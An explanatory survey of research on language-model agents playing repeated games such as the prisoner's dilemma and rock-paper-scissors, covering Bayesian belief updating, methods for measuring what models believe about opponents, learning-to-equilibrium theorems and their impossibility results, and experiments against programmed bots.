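# How well language-model agents learn to predict each other in repeated games

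## Repeated games, language-model players and how their beliefs are measured

In a repeated game, the same players play the same game many times, and each sees what the others did in earlier rounds. Economists use repeated games to study ongoing relationships, such as price-setting between rival shops or cooperation between neighbours. Doing well usually depends on predicting what the other player will do, and the main evidence is the record of earlier rounds.

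Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also play these games. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) describes how agents built on these models have begun to search, compare and buy on people's behalf. Such agents may meet repeatedly, and researchers use small games to test whether each learns to predict the other's actions.

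### One match

In each round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two language models, both choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Two 2026 papers, *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* and *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, report matches between language models with these payoffs.

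A language model's only record of the match is the text in its prompt, so a program has to keep track of the game. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) worked out the usual procedure in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, using GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The program describes the payoff table in sentences, adds the record of earlier rounds, and prompts each model for a move before showing it the other's. It then adds both moves and both scores to the record and repeats the process for ten rounds. Any learning happens in context, because the prompt grows while the model's weights stay the same. Akata and colleagues labelled the two actions F and J so that a loaded word such as "defect" would not influence the choice. Later prompts often do use such words, and many also give the probability that the game continues and instruct the model to think step by step.

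Suppose that three rounds have passed. The first model has cooperated every time, while the second cooperated twice and then defected, so the first has 6 points and the second has 11. The first model's prompt contains the rules and the record of these rounds, but not the second model's instructions, reasoning trace or plans. From this, the first model must predict whether the defection was a single test or the start of permanent defection. The second model, which earned 5 points by defecting, must predict whether the first will retaliate and for how long. The record doesn't show how the first model responds to defection, because it had no occasion to retaliate before.

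### Strategies, best responses and equilibrium

The stage game is a single round with its payoff table. The history is the record of all players' past actions. Kang writes the history before round *t* as *h*ᵗ = (*a*¹, …, *a*ᵗ⁻¹), where each *a* lists what both players did in one round. A strategy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, after every possible history. In Kang's notation, it is a function from the set of all histories to probability distributions over the player's own actions. "Cooperate in round four" is not a strategy, because it doesn't specify what the player would do after other histories. An observer of one match sees only the realised path, which is the sequence of actions the players took, and many different strategies can produce the same path.

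A belief is a probability distribution over the opponent's strategies or next actions, where "opponent" means the other player, whether or not the players' interests conflict. A best response is the strategy or action with the highest expected payoff given a belief. If the opponent cooperates with probability *p* in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating earns 3*p* on average and defecting earns 5*p* + (1 − *p*), which is 1 + *p* more. Defecting is therefore the best response to any belief. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. In a single round, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect.

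Repetition changes this, because a move now can alter the opponent's moves later. Suppose that after every round there is a 70 per cent chance of another. Two players who cooperate until the other defects, and then defect for good, can each expect 3 ÷ 0.3 = 10 points from the match. A player who defects at once gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of about 7.3. Neither gains by defecting first, so this pair of strategies is an equilibrium, but permanent defection by both is also an equilibrium. If the players know which round is the last, both defect in it because nothing follows. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so they defect from the start.

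The information in the prompt about the game's length therefore matters a good deal. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, gave their model the 70 per cent continuation probability but ran every game for thirty rounds. At that probability, a game would last at least thirty rounds about once in 31,000 tries. Conclusions about the "optimal" move in such an experiment depend on the game described in the prompt.

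### The standard fixed strategies

In much of the research, a short program replaces one of the two models. A fixed program follows the same rule against every model, so a difference in results cannot come from an opponent that adapted differently. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) gives this as a reason for using thirteen such programs. A fixed program also gives the researcher a correct answer to score against. Five programs recur in the research. The totals below are expected points over a whole match, assuming the payoffs above and a 70 per cent chance of continuing.

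| Strategy | Rule | Best response | Points from best response | Points from always defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperates in every round | Always defect | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Always defect | Defects in every round | Always defect | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperates first, then copies the other player's last move | Cooperate | 10 | 7.3 |
| Grim trigger | Cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects for good | Cooperate | 10 | 7.3 |
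| Random | Cooperates with probability 0.5 in every round | Always defect | 10 | 10 |

At this continuation probability, there is only a weak reason to cooperate with tit-for-tat, since defecting once and then returning to cooperation would earn 9.9. Doing the same against grim trigger would reduce earnings considerably, because grim trigger never cooperates again after a defection.

Tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always-cooperate all play identically against a player who has only ever cooperated, so that player cannot tell them apart. In the match above, the second model has just defected but still cannot tell which of the three it faces until its opponent moves in round four. If the opponent cooperates, that rules out tit-for-tat and grim trigger. If the opponent defects, that rules out always-cooperate, and the second model can distinguish the other two only by cooperating and seeing whether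 the opponent cooperates in the next round.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues showed their model only the ten most recent rounds. If both players defected in all ten, the model cannot tell whether the opponent is playing tit-for-tat, a grim trigger that has already been triggered, or a strategy of always defecting. Failing to name tit-for-tat at that point is not an error of inference, because the model no longer sees the earlier rounds that would distinguish these strategies.

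### One Bayesian update in full

Bayes' rule gives the standard for how much a belief should change. Suppose the opponent is one of two types, neither of which reacts to what the agent does. Type A cooperates with probability 0.8 in every round, and type B with probability 0.3. The agent initially thinks the two types are equally likely. The opponent then cooperates in the first two rounds and defects in the third.

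Type A produces that sequence with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, and type B with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063. Since both types started out equally likely, the probability of type A is now 0.128 ÷ (0.128 + 0.063), or 0.67. The forecast for the next round is the average of the two types' probabilities, weighted by how likely each type is: 0.67 × 0.8 + 0.33 × 0.3, about 0.64.

| After observing | Probability of type A | Log-odds of type A | Forecast of cooperation |
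|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Cooperate | 0.73 | +0.98 | 0.66 |
| Cooperate | 0.88 | +1.96 | 0.74 |
| Defect | 0.67 | +0.71 | 0.64 |

The log-odds column gives the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. On this scale, applying Bayes' rule means adding a number for each move. Each cooperation adds ln(0.8 ÷ 0.3) = +0.98, and the defection adds ln(0.2 ÷ 0.7) = −1.25. A defection shifts the log-odds more than a cooperation does because B is 3.5 times as likely as A to defect, while A is only 2.7 times as likely as B to cooperate.

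In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) use this form to compare the change in a model's log-odds after each action with the change that Bayes' rule prescribes. A model that went from 0.88 only down to 0.80 after the defection would have moved in the right direction, but by less than half the right amount. With types like these, the order of the actions doesn't matter because the changes are added together. Defect–cooperate–cooperate must lead to the same 0.67, so a model that gives extra weight to the first or latest round is departing from Bayes' rule.

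The calculation divides belief only among the types it starts with. If the opponent played tit-for-tat, the calculation would still settle on some mixture of A and B. The next section covers the conditions under which such learning leads players to correct forecasts, and from there to equilibrium.

### Five ways to measure what a model believes

The simplest way to measure a model's beliefs is to ask for them. In the crudest version, used in *Words or Deeds?* (2026), the model reads the record of a prisoner's dilemma between a person and an AI agent and answers with one letter for what the person will do next. Asking for a probability gives more information. When the opponent is a program, the researcher knows the true probability and can score the stated one by its squared error, as Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) do in *Beyond Successful Play*. If the opponent in the worked example is really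 type A, the Bayesian forecast of 0.64 has a squared error of about 0.03, compared with 0.09 for a constant forecast of 0.5. Where nobody knows the true probability, the score compares the forecast with the move itself, coded 1 or 0 (the Brier score), and a constant 0.5 scores 0.25. These baselines are necessary because a forecast that cannot beat a constant, or the opponent's past frequency of cooperation, gives no sign that the model has learned anything about this opponent.

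A next-move forecast reveals little about what the model expects after other histories. Some experiments with people avoid this problem. In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026), for example, participants choose whole strategies at the start of a match and state their beliefs about others' strategies.

A more serious problem with asking a model for its beliefs is that the number it reports may have nothing to do with its choice. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proposes two checks and tries them on medical diagnosis. First, the report should contain all the relevant information the model has. A researcher who has the stated probability should not be able to guess the truth any better by also seeing the model's action. If the action does help, the model left information out of its report. Second, as the stated probability of illness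 rises, the model's choices should shift towards those that suit an ill patient. Neither check requires an assumption about the model's preferences.

Failing these tests is more informative than passing them. An agent that acts at random and reports random numbers passes the first. An agent that passes both behaves as if it holds the belief it states, but Yamin and colleagues point out that a sophisticated deceiver could do the same. They also put the two questions in separate contexts, because asking for a forecast can change the play that follows. This separation is impossible with human subjects.

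A second method is to read the probabilities a model assigns to the answer tokens. A model assigns a probability to every candidate word before writing one, and these probabilities are available for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Tirapongprasert and colleagues cut their model's reasoning trace after each sentence, appended a multiple-choice question about which of the five programs it was facing, and recorded the probabilities of the five letters. This let them track beliefs that formed and collapsed within a single round of reasoning.

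But the experimenter writes the menu, which may suggest "tit-for-tat" to a model that had not considered it. Models can also favour a particular letter regardless of the option it labels. And token probabilities are easy to misread when the question is about the next move. A model that is quite sure its opponent cooperates 60 per cent of the time should answer "cooperate" with a probability near 1, since that is the better guess. That probability reflects the model's confidence in its answer, not how often it expects the opponent to cooperate.

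A model's stated confidence can differ widely from its token-based confidence. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found stated confidence to be 25 to 60 percentage points higher on the same test items, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that the choice of measuring procedure can determine which of the two looks better. The distinction between them is also unclear in practice. Sobotka and colleagues use the term "verbal belief" for a written-out distribution in some tasks and a set of token probabilities in others.

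The third method uses a model's internal activations instead of its answers. Researchers train a probe, which is a simple classifier, to read some quantity from those activations. Sobotka and colleagues generated thousands of games with known opponents and recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model chose. They then trained linear probes to recover the opponent's strategy and scored them on games held back from training. A good score means that the activations contain this information when the model chooses, even if the model never reports it.

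A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Researchers can test this by steering, which means pushing the activations along the direction the probe has found and checking whether the model's choice changes. A probe may also do some of the inferring itself. To check for this, Sobotka and colleagues trained an equally simple predictor on the raw record of play. It performed almost as well as the probe for an opponent with fixed action probabilities, which can be estimated largely by counting past moves. It stayed near chance for harder quantities, such as the equilibrium of an unfamiliar payoff table, so the probe is better evidence in those cases that the model had worked something out. Probing and steering require access to the activations, so outside researchers cannot apply them to closed models such as GPT-5.

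Researchers can build a behavioural model from the recorded moves alone. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, define such a model as a function that takes the latest actions and reward, updates an internal state, and returns probabilities for the player's next move. Researchers fit its parameters to some recorded games and then test it on others.

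*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) fits several competing behavioral models to the same choices. One learns which actions were rewarded and does not represent an opponent. Another tracks how often the opponent chose each action, and a third also anticipates how its own choice will influence the opponent. If the third fits best, and simulated play from it resembles the real play, that is some evidence that the player reasons about the opponent's reasoning. The method works equally well on closed language models and on people.

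Its weakness is that different processes can produce the same choices. The winner is only the best of the candidates tested. Wang and colleagues had a program search widely for candidates, but still caution that one that fits well may not match the real causes of behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a player that defects in every round may expect its opponent to defect, expect it to choose at random, or have no expectation at all, and the player's moves fit each account equally well.

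The fifth method is to give the model the correct belief about its opponent and see whether it plays better. If it does, it had lacked that belief. If it still plays poorly, the problem is in how it turns the belief into an action. In an early version of this test in 2023, Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that its opponent would defect once and then always cooperate. GPT-4 defected in every round, which maximises its own points, so its refusal to cooperate with such a player may not have come from a failure to see the pattern.

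Xie and colleagues made the test more precise. Their opponents are programs that predict the model's next move, and the researchers gave GPT-5.4 that prediction, taken directly from the simulator. As a control, they supplied predictions shuffled between rounds, because any number in the prompt might change the model's behaviour, but only the right one should improve it. If the right predictions help and the shuffled ones don't, this shows that the model can use a belief it is given, perhaps by following a very simple rule, but it doesn't show what the model would have inferred on its own.

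### Why good payoffs do not prove good prediction

Payoff is the easiest thing to record, but it is a poor substitute for any of these measures. Xie and colleagues use a hide-and-seek game in which the seeker wins by matching the opponent's action. A seeker goes left whether it puts the chance that the opponent is hiding there at 0.51 or 0.99. Every forecast on the same side of 0.5 leads to the same move and the same score, so a model can win consistently with badly wrong probabilities.

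The prisoner's dilemma is worse in this respect. Against an opponent that does not react, defecting scores more whatever the player predicts, so the player can choose the best move without knowing anything else about the opponent. Against the random program, always defecting averages 3 points a round and always cooperating averages 1.5. Tirapongprasert and colleagues observed this problem in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small open-weight model from 2025. By the end of its reasoning, the model correctly identified the random player only 26 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing among five options, yet it put a probability of 0.87 on defecting, the best response.

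A program that always defects earns the maximum against three of the five fixed strategies in the table. Its total against all five is 44.7 points, 89 per cent of the 50 available to a player that knew each opponent's strategy from the first round. It loses the remaining points against tit-for-tat and grim trigger, the only two strategies that react to the other player's moves.

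## What Bayesian learning theory predicts when players learn about each other

The Bayesian update above was for an opponent that never reacts. When two agents play each other, both are learning, and what each does next depends on what it has learned so far. Kalai and Lehrer (1993) proved in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* that such players can still learn to predict each other, and that their play then comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium. The theorem requires a condition on the players' initial beliefs, and much of the later theory is about how often that condition can hold.

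### A learning opponent is still a fixed target

Suppose the opponent applies the same update to the agent. It starts out believing that types A and B are equally likely, and it cooperates only when its probability for A, the more cooperative type, is above 0.7, so it defects in round one. The agent cooperates in rounds one and two and defects in round three. The opponent's probability for A rises above 0.7 after round one and falls back below it after round three, so the opponent cooperates in rounds two and three and defects in round four.

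The learning player's opinion of the agent changed after every round. But anyone who knew its initial belief, its way of updating and its rule for choosing could have worked out its move after any history. Together, these define a function from histories to actions, which is a strategy. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) also notes that a strategy already encodes how a player will behave as it learns.

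The same is true of a language model if its weights, instructions and sampling settings stay fixed during the match. Together, they determine the probability of each action after every history. The agent doesn't have to track the opponent's changing beliefs, because the rule that produces them stays the same. But that rule is hard to learn because there are far more possibilities than in a set of five programs.

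### From a grain of truth to equilibrium

In Kalai and Lehrer's setting, the game never ends, and each player values each round less than the one before by a constant factor, called its discount factor. Each player knows its own payoffs and sees every past move, but it need not know its opponent's payoffs or assume that its opponent is rational. It starts with a belief about the opponent's strategy, plays a best response to that belief, and updates the belief by Bayes' rule.

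A player's initial belief about the opponent's strategy, together with the player's own strategy, gives a probability for every possible history of play. This probability is an average over the strategies the opponent might be using, weighted by how likely the player thinks each one is. The belief contains a "grain of truth" if it gives the opponent's true strategy a probability *c* above zero, however small. The true strategy then contributes *c* times a history's true probability to the average, so the player's probability for that history is at least that large.

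This limits how long the player can keep forecasting badly. Each bad forecast tends to push the player's probability for the history further below the true one, but it can never be too low by more than a factor of 1/*c*. The player's probabilities for everything still to come approach those of an observer who knew both strategies from the start. Blackwell and Dubins proved the general result in 1962, and economists call it merging of opinions. If the opponent chooses each move by tossing a coin, the player learns to forecast 0.5 but never learns how the coin will land.

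In a game with two actions, the squared errors of the player's forecasts, added up over the whole match, have an expected total of at most ½ ln(1/*c*). If the player initially gave the true strategy a probability of *c* = 1/100, this bound is about 2.3. The player can therefore expect to be wrong by 0.5 or more in at most about nine rounds, and by 0.1 or more in at most about 230, even if the match never ends.

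A grain of truth is sufficient for good forecasts but not always necessary. For example, a player may believe that the opponent cooperates at some fixed rate, with every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. This belief contains no grain of truth because it gives no single rate positive probability, yet the player's next-round forecasts still converge to the true rate.

Since each player best-responds to its updated belief, each eventually best-responds to a nearly correct forecast of the path ahead. This need not be a Nash equilibrium, because the players may be wrong about what would happen after moves that neither of them makes. Kalai and Lehrer's result still holds, and Norman (2022) sketches why in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*. The argument changes each player's actual strategy only after histories that the other player could reach by deviating on its own. After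 those histories, the new strategy does what the other player believes it would do. The realised path stays the same, because those histories never occur. But each player's belief now fits the strategy it faces, so the new strategies are best responses to each other.

The players' observed play therefore comes to look like that of an approximate Nash equilibrium, even if their real strategies do not form one. For any tolerance, play after some round stays within that tolerance of an equilibrium in which no player could gain more than the tolerance by switching strategies. *Limits to Rational Learning* (Levy, 2015) showed that the result holds only for approximate equilibria, since play can remain far from every exact one.

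The theorem also leaves open which equilibrium the players reach. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) discusses an example from Kalai and Lehrer's paper, a family of trigger strategies for the prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until a set round, or until someone defects, and then defects for good. The family also includes the ordinary grim trigger, which has no set round. Whatever mixture of these strategies a player expects from its opponent, its best response is also in the family. It cooperates until the opponent seems likely enough to defect soon, then defects first. If two such players each give every strategy in the family some probability, both have a grain of truth. They end up either cooperating for ever or defecting for ever, depending on their initial beliefs.

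*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) points out that if tit-for-tat is added to this family, the family no longer contains the best response. This is easiest to see once both players have started to defect.

### Two players stuck in mutual defection

Two players with the payoffs of the opening match have just defected against each other. Each thinks the other is playing tit-for-tat, always defect, or a grim trigger that has already been set off. As long as a player keeps defecting, all three strategies defect in response, so the player is certain of defection and right every time, but its belief about which strategy it faces never changes.

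Whether that belief is correct matters a good deal. With a discount factor of 0.9 and payoffs expressed as weighted averages per round, defecting forever is worth 1. A player can instead test the opponent by cooperating for two rounds, then keep cooperating only if the opponent cooperates in the second.

| Opponent's strategy | Points in successive rounds | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 0, 3, 3, 3, … | 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 |
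| Always defect, or triggered grim trigger | 0, 0, 1, 1, … | 0.9² × 1 = 0.81 |

If tit-for-tat has probability *p*, the two-round test is worth 2.7*p* + 0.81(1 − *p*), which exceeds 1 when *p* is above about 0.10. A more cautious test is to cooperate once, defect in the next round, and resume cooperating if the opponent cooperated in that round. This is worth 2.64 against tit-for-tat and 0.90 against the others, which lowers the threshold to about 0.06. With a discount factor of 0.7, which corresponds to the opening match's chance of continuing, the threshold for the two-round test would be about 0.32.

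Neither tit-for-tat nor any trigger strategy would run such a test, because they never cooperate right after both players defect. Tit-for-tat can therefore make the best response a strategy outside Leike and colleagues' family.

Suppose that both players are playing tit-for-tat, and each gives the other only a 0.03 probability of doing so. Both have a grain of truth. Their forecasts are perfect, and defecting is a best response to what each believes. As the theorem implies, they also play as in a Nash equilibrium, here the one in which both always defect. Yet either could raise its average payoff from 1 to 2.7 by cooperating. They never collect the evidence that would correct their beliefs, because they expect to lose more payoff by collecting it than they would gain from it.

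A player can also make the opposite mistake. If it cooperates forever because it thinks it faces grim trigger, but the opponent would cooperate whatever happened, it gives up the 2 extra points it could earn each round by defecting and never sees evidence that it is wrong.

### Why the condition is hard to meet

A player cannot guarantee a grain of truth by giving a little probability to every strategy, because no forecasting method can predict every opponent. Nachbar's 1996 paper gives a short proof. For any rule that turns a history into a probability that the opponent will go left, there is an opponent who goes left whenever that probability is one half or less, and right whenever it is more. The rule is then wrong by at least 0.5 in every round. A language model's forecast is a rule of this kind, so the proof applies to it too.

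Every belief must therefore leave something out, which matters if it leaves out what a rational opponent would do. Nachbar (2003) showed in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* that this happens in many games. He places three requirements on the set of strategies that the players take seriously, and in a large class of games no set meets all three. The set must be learnable, so that a player's forecasts become accurate against any strategy in it. It must be consistent, meaning that it contains a best response to each player's own belief. It must also be diverse, meaning that if it contains a strategy, it also contains simple variants, such as the same rule with the actions relabelled.

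Matching pennies shows the conflict. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. Suppose each player is certain that the other shows heads with some fixed but unknown probability. That set of strategies is learnable and diverse. But a player who forecasts heads with probability 0.52 does best by choosing one side for certain, and switches sides as soon as the forecast drops below one half. Neither player is using a fixed probability, so each is certain of something false. Nachbar remarks that it is as though each were sure of being "more sophisticated than his opponent".

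The general proof uses what Nachbar calls an evil twin. For any deterministic strategy of the player who wants the coins to match, diversity guarantees the opponent a strategy that runs the same calculation and then shows the other face almost every time. If the first player could learn to predict this twin, it would find that it was losing nearly every round and that its strategy was therefore not a best response. The strategy can be optimal only if the player's belief prevents it from learning to predict the twin. Limiting the complexity of strategies doesn't solve this problem. If both players consider only strategies that remember the last ten rounds, the best response to such a belief has to remember more than ten.

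Nachbar's theorem applies to battle of the sexes, rock-paper-scissors and many coordination games however patient the players are, but it does not apply to the repeated prisoner's dilemma when the players are impatient. Defecting is the best action in a single round whatever the other player does, so an impatient player's best response is to defect every time, and almost any set of strategies includes that one. The prisoner's dilemma is the most common game in research on language models, and also one of the easiest cases for Bayesian learning theory.

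*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) gives a stronger negative result, without assuming that players use Bayes' rule. Two players play matching pennies for treats such as ice cream and milkshakes, and neither knows how much the other likes each treat. If both forecast well, they cannot both plan to choose a definite side, because one would foresee losing and switch. At least one must therefore intend to randomise, which a perfectly rational player does only when its two options are worth exactly the same to it.

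Suppose player B forecasts heads with probability 0.127, based on the record of play. B is indifferent only if its private tastes balance at exactly that number. B could have reached only finitely many forecasts by that round, while its tastes come from a continuous range, so the chance of an exact balance is zero. In every round, therefore, at least one player is forecasting badly. This argument covers players who care only about the current round, but Foster and Young extend it to patient players and to any learning rule based on observed moves, for two-player zero-sum games whose equilibria all require randomising over every action. When payoffs in these games are slightly uncertain, at least one player almost surely never learns to predict the other.

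An outside observer could easily miss this, because a player that best-responds to the opponent's past frequencies in matching pennies produces long-run frequencies that match the equilibrium even though its individual forecasts keep failing. Foster and Young's result also depends heavily on exact optimisation. A player that chooses somewhat randomly between nearly equal options can mix without being exactly indifferent. Norman cites a proof by Noguchi that players with carefully chosen initial beliefs can converge when they respond smoothly and only nearly optimally. Language models sample their answers, so Foster and Young's proof does not apply to them directly.

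### Accuracy only where play goes

Norman replies to Nachbar that players only need to be able to learn the paths that optimal play produces, not every path. Consider a coordination game in which the players get nothing if they choose the same action. If they choose different ones, they get 2 each or 1 each, depending on who chooses which. An evil twin that copies the other player's action every round hurts that player but also earns nothing. A rational opponent that could predict play would never do this, so a player loses nothing by being unable to learn it. In matching pennies, by contrast, the twin wins every round, and Norman calls such an opponent an evil genius.

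The difference shows up in what a player can earn by committing to one action.

| Game | Opponent does its worst | Opponent does what suits it best | Least a correct predictor can earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies (win 1, lose −1) | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Coordination game above | 0 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column shows the lowest average payoff an opponent can force on a player that predicts the opponent correctly and responds well. Nachbar's theorem covers games where the first figure is below the last for both players, however patient they are. Norman's weaker requirement fails only where the second figure is below the last and the players are impatient enough. Under Norman's requirement, coordination games and battle of the sexes are no longer problem cases, but matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors still are.

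Norman also gives a positive example, in which two players in a coordination game each start with a uniform belief over all strategies whose memory does not exceed a known limit. Once they happen to coordinate, repeating the same actions is simple and optimal, so each player's behavior stays within what the other can learn. Their play settles near an equilibrium. The players must know the memory limit because without it, an opponent could always act in unexpected ways later. Kang bases a convergence proof for language-model agents on Norman's condition.

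Another approach is to construct a set of strategies large enough to contain the best responses to its own members. This is difficult because a player that predicts its opponent by simulating it must also simulate the opponent's simulation of the player, and so on without end. Leike and colleagues avoid this regress with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers whether a given program will output 1 with more than a given probability, even if that program also consults the oracle. A program could ask the oracle which of its own two outputs is more likely and then produce the other. The oracle keeps its answers consistent by choosing between them at random with equal probability, which makes both outputs equally likely.

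With such an oracle, the set contains every computable strategy as well as the best responses to beliefs over the set. Wyeth and colleagues corrected and completed the earlier work, proving that Bayesian players who hold these beliefs in a known repeated game satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's condition and approach equilibrium. All the players must use the same oracle. A program can approximate it ever more closely, but no program can compute how close the approximation is. The construction proves that a rich set with a grain of truth exists, but it doesn't show that any actual agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth.

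### Predictions that experiments can test

Researchers cannot run an experiment with language models forever or directly inspect a model's initial belief, but the theory still has consequences that they can observe in a finite match.

1. Forecast error falls as rounds accumulate. If an agent starts with equal belief in five fixed programs and faces one of them, its squared errors should add up to no more than about 0.8 on average, however long the match. Forecasts that stayed wrong by 0.3 would pass that total in nine rounds. The comparison needs many matches, because an unlucky run of moves can mislead any learner for a while.

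2. Each move changes the agent's log-odds by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, as in the earlier worked update. A move that was equally likely under both strategies should change nothing, so one more defection in the stuck match should leave the probability of tit-for-tat where it was.

3. The order of the evidence makes no difference against a memoryless opponent. If every fixed rate of cooperation is equally likely at first, seven cooperations in ten rounds give a forecast of 8/12, or 0.67, in whatever order they came. This holds only if the agent knows that the opponent is memoryless. Otherwise three defections at the end may be sound evidence that the opponent has changed its behaviour or is retaliating.

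4. Play approaches an equilibrium of the repeated game, provided that the initial beliefs meet the conditions above. In a prisoner's dilemma with patient players this rules out little, since permanent cooperation and permanent defection both qualify. A coordination game gives a better test, because players who keep missing each other after many rounds are not converging. The theorem sets no deadline, so a ten-round match can show only the direction of movement.

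5. Errors about untried moves may persist. After a hundred rounds of mutual defection, an agent can forecast the next move perfectly and still be wrong about how the opponent would answer cooperation. That alone is no sign of faulty updating. A researcher can check by making the agent's move for it and having it cooperate once. If the opponent cooperates in the next round, that rules out always defect and grim trigger, and the agent's probability for tit-for-tat should jump to 1. It cannot do so if the agent's belief is misspecified and gave tit-for-tat no probability to begin with.

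## Inferring a fixed opponent's strategy from past rounds

A program that follows the same rule for the whole match is the easiest opponent to learn about. An agent's forecasts of such an opponent should improve as the history grows, provided that the agent initially gives the program's actual rule a nonzero probability. Rock-paper-scissors tests this better than the prisoner's dilemma because no single move is always best. A habit that beats one program fails against another, so a player that beats many different programs is probably using the history.

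### Fifteen bots with exploitable patterns

Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and the open-weight GPT OSS 120B play rock-paper-scissors against fifteen programmed bots. Each model played every bot twenty times in November and December 2025. Matches lasted 300 rounds, and the model's prompt included all earlier rounds of the match. A win earned 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The human data came from an earlier experiment by Brockbank and Vul, in which 411 people played the same bots.

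Seven of the bots do not adapt. Each has a rule that turns recent play into a next move, and it follows the rule 90 per cent of the time. The four simplest rules depend on a single earlier move:

- step forward from the bot's own last move, which means playing whatever beats it (paper after rock, scissors after paper, rock after scissors)
- step backward from its own last move
- play whatever beats the opponent's last move
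- copy the opponent's last move

Two more bots step forward, step backward or repeat depending on whether they won, lost or tied the last round. The most complex bot also considers its own previous step. A player that knew a bot's rule could win about 90 per cent of rounds, while a player choosing at random wins a third.

Bots that choose their move based on the last result can be hard to exploit. One bot repeats its move after a win, steps forward after a loss and steps backward after a tie. Suppose a player notices it stepping forward and always plays the move that beats a forward step. Each time the player wins, the bot has just lost, so it steps forward again and the player usually wins again. But when one of the bot's random moves produces a tie, the bot steps backward next, which leads to another tie. Similarly, one loss for the player leads to more losses. Over a long match the player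 wins only about a third of the rounds, even though its prediction is right for long stretches.

The human results follow this order of difficulty. *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (Cross, Brockbank and colleagues, 2025) reports that people won between 57.9 and 66.5 per cent of rounds against the four simplest bots. They won 41.3 and 39.7 per cent against the two that react to the last result, and 34.1 per cent, which is no better than chance, against the most complex bot.

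Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people overall, most clearly against the two bots that react to the last result. They also came close to the best possible win rate earlier in the match than people did. People ended up with similar win rates, so much of the models' lead came from learning faster. GPT OSS 120B did worse than people, and its win rate fell as the match went on. Wang and colleagues suggest that it could not use a long history, but they did not test this.

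Nobody beat the most complex bot, even though 300 rounds should have provided enough data to learn its rule. The rule depends on the bot's last two moves and the last result, which makes 27 combinations. If these came up equally often, each would appear about eleven times, so a player that tallied the bot's next move after each one would have had enough data well before the end.

The models and people did not play under quite the same conditions. The models' prompts contained the whole match, whereas people saw the moves after each round and had to remember them. But the researchers told people that the bot's strategy was fixed. The models' prompt did not mention this, though it did include an instruction to consider the opponent's strategy before choosing.

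The other eight bots adapt. Each tallies some pattern in the player's moves, such as what the player tends to do after a loss, and always plays the move that beats the one it predicts. Such a bot still has a fixed strategy, and a player that worked out what it tallies could exploit it. All players won less often against these bots. People and GPT OSS 120B won less than a third of the time against the two hardest, which means the bots were exploiting them. The two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 avoided being exploited, but did only slightly better than random play.

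### What the fitted programs keep track of

To find out how the players won, Wang and colleagues looked for short computer programs that could predict each player's moves. They used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score well. The search began with a program that gave each move a probability of one third. Later versions scored higher if they predicted moves in unseen games and had simple code. For each player, the researchers picked the simplest program whose predictions were almost as good as the best one's. The program for Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned a typical probability of 0.49 to the moves the model made, compared with 0.33 for guessing.

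Every chosen program keeps a running tally of the opponent's moves, but in different detail. The programs for people and for GPT OSS 120B count only how often the opponent has played rock, paper and scissors. The programs for the two Gemini models keep nine counts, one for each possible pair of consecutive moves. The program for GPT 5.1 keeps 27, because it counts how often each move followed each possible pair of previous moves.

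The bot that steps forward plays rock, paper and scissors about equally often, so the three-number tally doesn't help predict its next move. In the nine-number tally, the row for rock is mostly paper, so the program predicts paper after rock and leans towards scissors. Wang and colleagues conclude that the stronger models win more because they model the opponent in more detail.

The programs also have a payoff table, which gives a different explanation for some of the wins. It records how well each of the player's own moves has done. In every program except the one for GPT OSS 120B, it does this separately for each pair of moves in the previous round. A player can beat the forward-stepping bot with this table alone, by learning that scissors wins after the bot has played rock, without predicting that the bot will play paper next. In the human program, the tally cannot help against this bot,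 so the player must rely on the payoff table.

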